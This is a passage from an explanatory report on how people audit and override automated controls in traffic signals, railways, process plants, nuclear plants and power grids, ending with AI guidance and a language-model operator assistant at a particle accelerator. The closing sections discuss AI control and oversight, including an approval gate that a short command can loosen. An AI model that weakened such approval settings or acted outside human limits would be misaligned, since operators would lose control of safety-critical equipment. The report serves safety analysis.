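Of the 45 agencies in Stevanovic's survey, 38 had an adaptive system in operation and five had shut theirs down. The National Academies chapter on deployments lists their reasons:

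| Agency | Reasons |
|---|---|
| 1 | Unsuitable detector layout and other operational problems |
| 2 | Budget cuts, staff reassignments, and construction work that removed many detectors |
| 3 | Operational problems; it converted most of the signals, but not all |
| 4 | Incompatibility with the signals on motorway entry ramps |
| 5 | No operational benefit, and problems with hardware and software |

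Only one of the five mentioned staff, and its problem was that people had moved to other work, not that they lacked the skills. *Massively Parallelizable Approach for Evaluating Signalized Arterial Performance Using Probe-based data* (2020) nevertheless cites Stevanovic as saying that agencies removed systems because they lacked trained staff. That may be partly true, because "operational problems" can include mistakes by people who don't know the system. The survey's chapter on lessons learned attributes complaints such as skipped phases more to inexperience, poor local support or faulty hardware than to the systems' design.

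Lack of expertise was a more obvious problem among agencies in general. About 31% of users said they knew their system very well, 38% said they had a good working knowledge, 24% said they understood it but weren't specialists, and 7% said they had only a limited understanding. Users rated themselves, so the true figures may be worse. According to the National Academies summary of the survey, users rarely had the chance to fully learn how to operate their system, and most agencies were short of staff and couldn't afford comprehensive training.

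Many agencies bought adaptive control to save the work of retiming signals. They found that it needed fewer technicians but more engineers who could supervise it. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Arterial Management Program* reports that agencies make a similar mistake with signal upgrades in general, expecting less maintenance and so underestimating the staff, money and skills they will need.

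Despite these problems, 73% of the users in Stevanovic's survey would have installed the same system again. The survey is from 2010, and five shutdowns are too few to rank the causes. In the recent U.S. Department of Transportation survey, only 79 of 221 state districts and 46 of 217 local agencies had adaptive control.

### What would a machine-written program still need?

Researchers have tested SignalClaw, EvolveSignal and EvoSignal only in simulation. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents in transport, finds support for using language models during operation to explain incidents, suggest strategies and adjust controllers within limits. It finds no evidence that they control signals better than specialised methods.

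Before a town ran a machine-written program on a street, it would need at least the following:

- **Requirements that include everyone.** Lei and colleagues give their program only vehicle measurements, so the town would have to add pedestrians and a longest permitted red.
- **Limits outside the program.** The cabinet should enforce the safe pairs, yellow times, minimum greens and longest red, whatever phase the program requests. Ault and colleagues already keep yellow lights and conflicting phases out of their learned policy's control.
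- **Sensors that exist.** SignalClaw's rule uses the average distance between vehicles on a lane, which the simulator supplies exactly. A wire loop in the road only detects whether a vehicle is above it. The town would need cameras or radar, and tests with missing and wrong readings.
- **A period of shadow running.** The program calculates its commands beside the old controller for several weeks without switching any lamps, and traffic engineers examine the cases where the two disagree.
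- **A supervised trial.** The program runs one junction while a technician stands by to switch to the old timing plan, and a log records the measurements behind every command.

Shadow running can reveal absurd commands, but it can't show how the program would perform. If the program would have switched to B and the old controller held A, nobody sees the queue that would have formed on A. The trial has to provide that evidence, so it should start at a junction where a long queue would do little harm.

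### Interlocking and control tables

Railways have a longer tradition of separating the decision to run a train from the check that it is safe. A signaller or a route-setting computer requests a route from one signal to the next. A separate system, the interlocking, checks whether the route is safe and keeps the signal at stop if it isn't. An inexperienced signaller can delay trains by requesting the wrong route, but normally can't make two trains collide.

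A control table specifies the interlocking by listing what each route requires. In this invented example, a single line reaches a station with two platforms. Movable rails called points send each train left or right. Section T0 contains the points, and T1 and T2 are the platform tracks. Signal 1 lets trains into the station, and signals 2 and 3 let them out of platforms 1 and 2.

| Route | Points | Sections that must be clear | Signals that must be red |
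|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 to platform 1 | Left | T0, T1 | 2, 3 |
| Signal 1 to platform 2 | Right | T0, T2 | 2, 3 |
| Platform 1 to the single line | Left | T0, single line | 1, 3 |
| Platform 2 to the single line | Right | T0, single line | 1, 2 |

The last two rows should also require a red signal at the far end of the single line, where trains enter from the opposite direction. Without this condition, both ends could get a green at once while the line is empty, and two trains would meet head-on. A signaller with no knowledge of programming could find this mistake by asking, for each row, where another train could come from.

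Normally one engineer prepares the table and another checks it against the track plan. Suppliers then turn the table into data for the interlocking computer. EN 50716 treats this data separately from the general program. Testers set up each route with every condition met and confirm that the signal clears. Then they remove one condition at a time and confirm that the signal stays red. The first row above has five conditions (the points, two sections and two signals), so it needs six tests.

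Engineers can also use a model checker or a solver to prove statements such as "signal 1 is never green while T0 is occupied", by the same kind of reasoning as in the proofs about the crossing. If they take the statements only from the faulty table, every test and proof will succeed even though the head-on collision is still possible. Checking a general rule that doesn't come from the table, such as "no two trains may have permission to enter the same section", would expose the omission.

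The interlocking also limits what a signaller can undo. The signaller can withdraw a train's permission to proceed at any time by turning the signal back to red. But if the train is already approaching, the points stay locked, typically for a few minutes, because it might not be able to stop before it reaches them.

### Passing a failed signal

When a track circuit or another detector fails, the interlocking treats the section as occupied and keeps the signal red. Trains would be stuck until the repair without some way past it. British practice, in outline, is as follows:

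1. The driver stops at the signal and contacts the signaller.
2. The signaller finds out, as far as possible, that the line ahead is clear. The signaller also checks that the points are in the right position, and may have to send somebody to secure them by hand.
3. The signaller gives the driver explicit permission to pass that signal, and the driver repeats it back.
4. The driver overrides the equipment that would otherwise brake the train at the red signal.
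5. The driver proceeds slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction.

The interlocking no longer guarantees that the section is empty and the points are locked, and the train is briefly without its automatic brake. Level crossings ahead may not have closed. If the signaller confuses two trains or two signals, the only protection left may be the driver watching the track ahead.

Low speed makes this tolerable. A train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 34 metres to stop from 25 km/h and about 350 metres from 80 km/h. A driver on a curve or in fog may see less than 100 metres ahead.

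### The Cambrian line incident

A failed signal shows red, so everyone knows something is wrong, but when signalling data was lost on the Cambrian lines in Wales in 2017, the signallers' screen showed no problem. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, reconstructs what happened.

Since 2011 the lines had used a signalling system without lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which appear on a screen in the cab. Signallers in Machynlleth enter temporary speed restrictions at a terminal, and a server sends them to the radio block centre. Seven restrictions were in force on the coast line at the time, all to give people at level crossings enough warning of approaching trains.

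Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted automatically because a train had requested a stretch of track it had already given up. The centre did this 10 to 12 times a year as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen. This restart erased the restrictions from the computer's memory, and the server should have sent them again.

The server failed to do so because one part of its program, called the operation thread, had stopped, probably due to a corrupted database. That thread also compared the radio block centre's restrictions with those the signallers had entered and updated the terminal, so the terminal kept the data from before the restart. It showed every restriction with a green flag, which meant "applied", and activated the button for resuming service.

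The signallers had to compare the screen with a printed list before pressing that button. The two matched, and trains were running again by about 11:19 p.m.

Three trains crossed the affected line the next morning without any driver reporting a problem. At about 10:02 a.m., a fourth went through a 30 km/h speed restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. At that speed, people who should get 24 seconds of warning at a level crossing would get 9. Nobody was hurt. The driver then reported the fault, and a technician found that no train was receiving the speed restrictions.

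There had been two other signs of the failure. After a normal restart, the flags turn red, disappear and come back green one by one. This time they would all have come back at once, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for that. An error message probably appeared briefly on a screen in the equipment room, where nobody normally works. RAIB doubted that signallers or technicians would have understood it, because neither their training nor the manual mentioned such messages.

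### How the check lost its value

The signallers' comparison was part of the safety design. The rules required safety integrity level 4, the highest, for the speeds sent to trains, but engineers had designed the server only for level 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on this comparison to make up the difference.

This depended on an independent screen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the upload fails after one restart in 1,000 and signallers overlook a visible failure one time in 100. If the screen shows the true state, trains run without restrictions after one restart in 100,000. If the fault that stops the upload also freezes the screen, even a perfect signaller can't notice it, and the rate rises to one in 1,000.

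The supplier's safety analysis required the screen to be consistent with the radio block centre, but neither the system requirements nor the software requirements specified that the data for the screen must take a different path from the upload. RAIB thought the programmers in Spain probably didn't know a separate path was necessary. The test for the screen also didn't include a failure of the thread.

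A simple change, storing the restrictions in memory that survives a restart, could have prevented the incident. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, was also developing a related system for a French high-speed line, and engineers made this change to its radio block centre before the system entered service. Ansaldo STS considered the change unnecessary in Wales because the signallers checked the screen.

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had asked for proof that the French version, on which the Welsh one was based, had been fully assessed. It accepted a review by the French railway SNCF that covered only the system before that change. Network Rail, which owns the line, also approved the safety documents without noticing that the review didn't cover the change.

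### Evidence from outside the display

The printed list beside the screen only helped the signallers compare what they had entered with what the screen displayed, and neither was evidence of what the trains received. The driver who reported the fault could compare the speed shown in the cab with a source outside the signalling system, because British drivers learn of speed restrictions from weekly notices. The other three drivers should have done the same, although RAIB noted that staff rely heavily on the cab display and may trust it over their memory of the notices.

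The checks that followed the incident look further along the path from the signaller to the train:

| Evidence | What it can confirm |
|---|---|
| Signallers' screen | What the server's program reports |
| Separate data logger | What passes between the computers |
| Test train | What the driver actually sees |

At first, staff at Machynlleth re-entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent a test train over the line. They later replaced these steps with a second, deliberate restart, during which they check the upload and then verify it independently with the data logger. Maintenance staff also check daily that the restrictions are being sent to trains.

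On the road, too, a control-room map that shows B as green because the controller ordered green can't show that a lamp has burnt out. The conflict monitor's voltage log is better evidence of what the lamps showed, and a camera pointed at them is better still.

Staff also have to preserve records when they repair a system. To get trains running again on 20 October, the technician and the supplier's engineer deleted the server's database, and its event log was overwritten. They saved the data logger's records, but RAIB could no longer confirm that the database had been corrupt. The supplier had to build a replica in France and work out from the software how the failure could have happened. Nobody had told the staff which data to save. ORR's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2021), a letter from the rail regulator, lists the recommendation to fix this as implemented.

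RAIB also recommended a technical solution so that signallers would no longer need to verify automatic uploads. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, reported that the regulator had closed this recommendation and planned no further action.

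## How are automated controls in power, water and process plants audited and overridden?

A process plant runs its protection system on separate equipment from its ordinary controllers, so one stopped program shouldn't disable both. A stopped program was behind the missing speed restrictions in Wales. Waterworks and power grids also have several layers of control, but grid operators cannot safely stop everything.

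### The layers of a process plant

A refinery furnace, for example, might heat oil to 350 °C as it flows through metal tubes. A regulating loop measures the oil's temperature at the outlet and adjusts a fuel valve to keep it at that target. Operators can watch the loop on their displays, change the target or move the valve themselves. If the oil reaches 365 °C, an alarm sounds. At 380 °C, a protection system with its own sensors, computer and fuel valve cuts off the fuel.

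Operators can usually see whether the protection system has acted, and they can trigger it with a button, but they can't change its logic or the 380 °C limit. Except for maintenance bypasses, changes must be reviewed first and made by authorised engineers. An operator struggling to keep the furnace running has a strong motive to raise the limit just when the plant needs that protection. Even well-meaning operators can weaken a plant's protection, as those at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling.

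Separation also limits what an intruder can do from an operator's screen. In 2017 attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the protection system and tried to reprogram it. A key switch on its controllers could have blocked the changes, but staff had left it in the programming position. The tampering made the controllers shut down the plant, which revealed the attack. An auditor can check the position of such a switch without reading any code.

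### Checking a shutdown with a cause-and-effect chart

A process engineer can check the furnace's shutdown logic on a cause-and-effect chart, where an X marks each effect that a cause triggers. This invented draft contains two mistakes:

| Cause | Close fuel valve | Stop oil pump |
|---|---|---|
| Oil flow below 20 m³/h | X | |
| Outlet above 380 °C | X | X |
| Oil leaking into the firebox | X | X |
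| Shutdown button | X | |

The engineer first checks, row by row, what each mark would do to the furnace. Stopping the pump is right if oil is leaking into the fire. But in the row for overheated oil, the second mark is wrong, because stopping the pump would leave the oil standing in hot tubes, where it would get even hotter.

Then the engineer goes through the columns and asks what else should trigger each effect. If the flame goes out, unburnt fuel collects in the hot firebox and may explode, but the chart has no row for loss of flame. To find both mistakes, the engineer has to understand furnaces but doesn't need to know how to program.

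Once the chart is correct, a technician simulates each cause while the furnace is out of service, and the engineer watches the physical valve and pump rather than their symbols on a screen. With the extra row, they have ten cells to check. They check the blank ones too, because a pump that stops when it should keep running is also a fault.

### Manual actuation in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have protection systems with several channels, each with its own sensors and computer. Suppose a system has four channels and acts when any two detect danger, and each channel independently fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The system fails only if at least three channels fail together, which happens about four times in a billion. But if all four run the same program, and an error in it stops them all once in every 10,000 times they are needed, the system fails about 25,000 times as often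 as it would if the channels failed only independently.

A manual shutdown button that sends its command through the automatic controller's program would fail if that program failed. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects plants with digital protection systems to have separate displays and controls in the main control room, so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand and see whether they work. This equipment must be independent of the digital system and different enough that the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Since 2023, applicants have been able to propose another approach if their design is comparably safe.

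A failure at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, which had no digital protection system, shows how a manual override can help when it reaches the equipment by a different path from the automatic command. On 25 February 1983 the protection system sent a shutdown command, but the two breakers that should have cut power to the control rods both failed to open. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Their switch also energised a second coil in each breaker, while the automatic command went only to a mechanism that had stuck. The regulator later had plants of this type connect the automatic command to the second coil as well.

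### Running a water system by hand

In November 2023, attackers took over a programmable logic controller at a pumping station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The station regulates water pressure for two nearby townships. An alarm alerted the authority, which took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. The water supply was never at risk. The attackers had probably found the controller on the internet, protected only by a default or weak password.

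This fallback worked because the authority could operate the pumps without the controller and only had to do so at one station. Suppose a larger utility loses the controllers at 20 unattended stations, and each one needs a visit every two hours. If a visit takes 20 minutes including the drive, one round takes 400 minutes of work, so the utility needs at least four people on every shift who know how to run the pumps. A fallback plan should include this staffing calculation as well as the instruction to switch to manual.

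### Why a power grid can't simply stop

Switching off the grid is not a safe fallback in the way that cutting off a furnace's fuel usually is, because traffic lights go dark, lifts stop and hospitals have to depend on their generators.

Grid operators also have very little time for some faults. When a grid loses generation, its frequency begins to fall at roughly

f × m / (2 × H) hertz per second

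Here f is the normal frequency, m is the missing share of generation, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply the grid's full output. With f = 50, m = 0.1 and H = 4, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz per second. In continental Europe, automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers at 49 hertz, which this grid would reach in 1.6 seconds if nothing else slowed the fall. Relays typically take about a tenth of a second to disconnect a short-circuited line.

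Operators deal with slower problems, such as a line carrying too much power. They can ask power stations to produce more or less, reroute power, or, as a last resort, cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest (load shedding). By 2003, North American rules gave operators both the authority and the responsibility to do this. They need this authority because the usual way to relieve a line, cutting power sales between regions, takes 30 to 60 minutes to work.

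### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 the operators at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, had that authority but didn't know they needed to use it. Their alarm program had stalled while processing an event, and the system wasn't set up to warn them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company calls about a line that disconnected and reconnected; FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm for it |
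| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled alarm program moves to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third major line disconnects |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working |

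The operators dismissed the neighbour's call because it didn't match their own screens. The failing servers had automatically paged the computer staff, who didn't tell the control room. After the restart, the staff's diagnostics showed every process running, and they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. Pens on the wall charts kept drawing the last valid measurements as flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

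For most of this time, the operators could still read measurements and send commands. The override worked, but they had no reason to use it. A simple safeguard would have been a test alarm every five minutes and a separate timer that buzzed if one failed to arrive. This would have alerted the control room by about 14:20, 45 minutes before the first of the three lines disconnected.

Shortly after 4 p.m. the failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, interrupting about 61,800 megawatts of load. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented this by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, and estimated that cutting 1,500 megawatts would have been enough. Judged by megawatts alone, cutting that load was the better choice once the risk of a collapse exceeded 1,500 / 61,800, or 2.4%.

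In *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the North American reliability organisation NERC (2004) traced the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and refused to accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. That seems fair to the companies, whose staff had restarted a server without checking its most important function, but less fair to the operators, because the alarm didn't sound.

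### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage rose too high, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. The voltage in a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus of it, and the voltage rises unless something absorbs the surplus. Spain relied on three main kinds of equipment for this:

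| Equipment | Response to rising voltage |
|---|---|
| Conventional generators | Automatic, but some absorbed less than the rules required |
| Wind and solar plants | None, because they absorbed a fixed proportion of their output |
| Shunt reactors (large coils) | None until an operator connected them |

Keeping reactive power in fixed proportion to output could make high voltage worse. A solar plant that produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power will absorb only 10 if its output drops to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage is already too high.

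ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, reconstructs what happened. That morning, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. The voltage dipped during these swings, so operators disconnected reactors. They also calmed the swings, but the steps they took left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators didn't have time to connect the rest.

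At 12:32:57 a first group of generators, producing 355 megawatts, disconnected. Groups producing another 1,655 megawatts in total followed 19 and 20 seconds later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more generators. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

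The automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. It disconnects customers when frequency is low, but this also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise an already high voltage further.

No human could have managed the last 24 seconds before Spain's April 2025 blackout, but the voltage had been varying noticeably since about 10:30. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025), Spain's deputy prime minister said earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return. pv magazine reports that one obstacle the panel found was the lack of a live display showing operators the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what the generators supplied.

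The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and that such equipment can't replace the continuous control that certain generators were required to provide. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, puts more emphasis on how the grid was run. It draws on the panel's interim findings, not the final ones. The panel, whose leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, found no single cause and did not assign liability.

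EPRI, a US research institute, counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours, and at one point disconnected 17 within ten minutes. Control rooms typically have software that checks whether the grid could survive the next fault, but it often runs only every five to fifteen minutes. If operators make 20 changes after a run, its result doesn't account for any of them.

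Some grids leave this switching to automatic equipment. EPRI reports that France does so for about half of its comparable devices. It also reports that 35 of them switched in quick succession during a fault in Sweden in 2022 and helped to prevent a collapse. Automatic switching is therefore a plausible remedy for Spain, though neither EPRI nor the panel, in its presentation, claims that it alone would have prevented the blackout. Badly tuned equipment could also switch reactors in and out with every swing.

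The grid operators' authority to depart from the market's schedule may also have mattered. In recordings that Endesa supplied, they mention a shortage of generators able to control the voltage in the south, and describe the market's practice of using the cheapest plants first as an obstacle to getting more. EPRI could not tell from the recordings whether the operators thought they were allowed to depart from that order. A written rule could settle in advance whether they are, as the procedure for the overflowing tank does for the operator on shift.

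### Guidance on AI in industrial control

On 3 December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published non-binding principles for AI in industrial control. The principles include advice that companies consider whether established technology would do the job before turning to AI.

CISA and its partners advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Staff can review AI recommendations like any other proposed change, but when AI acts on the process directly, problems can grow before operators notice. The plant should therefore set thresholds at which a person has to step in. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and that it is unclear whether current methods of explaining AI are good enough for industrial plants.

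Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's output can get before they switch. For the furnace, the plant might return to the ordinary regulating loop whenever the temperature under AI control strays more than 8 °C from its target. That would leave 7 °C before the alarm and 22 °C before the shutdown.

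The agencies warn that operators may lose the skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate thermometer or a machine's vibration, and teaching them what to do if the two don't match. Bainbridge's problem remains, because people who only check the controller get little practice at running the plant.

The principles list uses of AI without always separating current uses from possible future ones. Their worked example, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. Some modern programmable controllers do run small trained models, for example to spot unusual readings. Learned policies are also used for direct control. The Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning controller had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that operators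 had previously set by hand. The plant adopted it permanently the following year. These are the companies' own accounts of one distillation process, and they are not evidence about a national grid.

### Approving an AI's plan at a particle accelerator

A language model helps to operate the Advanced Light Source in California, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025), in *Osprey*, describe the software behind it, which works like this:

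1. An operator types a request in ordinary English.
2. The language model turns it into a defined task and selects the tools it needs.
3. It writes a complete plan, which the operator can approve, edit or reject.
4. It carries out the steps that only read data and writes code for the rest.
5. The software pauses before any step that would change the machine and shows the operator what it is about to do.

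In one example, an operator asked for an experiment on the accelerator's insertion devices, which are rows of magnets with an adjustable gap. The software had to look up the largest and smallest gaps of the previous three days, move each device through 30 settings from one to the other and back, and measure the beam size at each setting. An expert would normally need a couple of hours to prepare this.

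An operator who reads the plan can judge whether the steps are in a sensible order and whether this is a good time to run the experiment. The operator can also decide whether the experimental stations can tolerate the movement, which takes roughly six minutes per device, with a five-second wait and about one second of measurement at each setting.

However, the plan exists before the software looks up any data, so it can't contain the actual gaps. If a faulty record gives a smallest gap of zero, the plan still looks sensible, and the zero appears only later, in the code. A careful operator therefore has to check the code too, and confirm that it addresses the right magnets in a control system with more than 10,000 channels. The accelerator's fixed operating limits are a further safeguard, but a command to the wrong magnet could be within them.

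Hellert and colleagues report no test of which errors operators catch or how long they take. The software waits for an answer, so operators have no deadline, but someone who has just been spared two hours of work may not want to spend 20 minutes checking the result.

Every step that controls the accelerator requires approval, but this requirement is a software setting. Other users can run the software fully automatically, and a short typed command can change how much approval it requires. An auditor should therefore find out who can change this setting and whether the log records the changes. The paper's other example, which ranks wind turbines by efficiency, is a tutorial with invented data, so it provides no evidence about approval in a working power system.

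Operators can delay an accelerator experiment while someone reads the code, but some grid failures happen too fast for that. During the Iberian grid failure, an operator who took even one minute to approve a command would have approved it after Spain had lost its connections to France and Morocco. For failures that fast, people can only approve the automatic response in advance.
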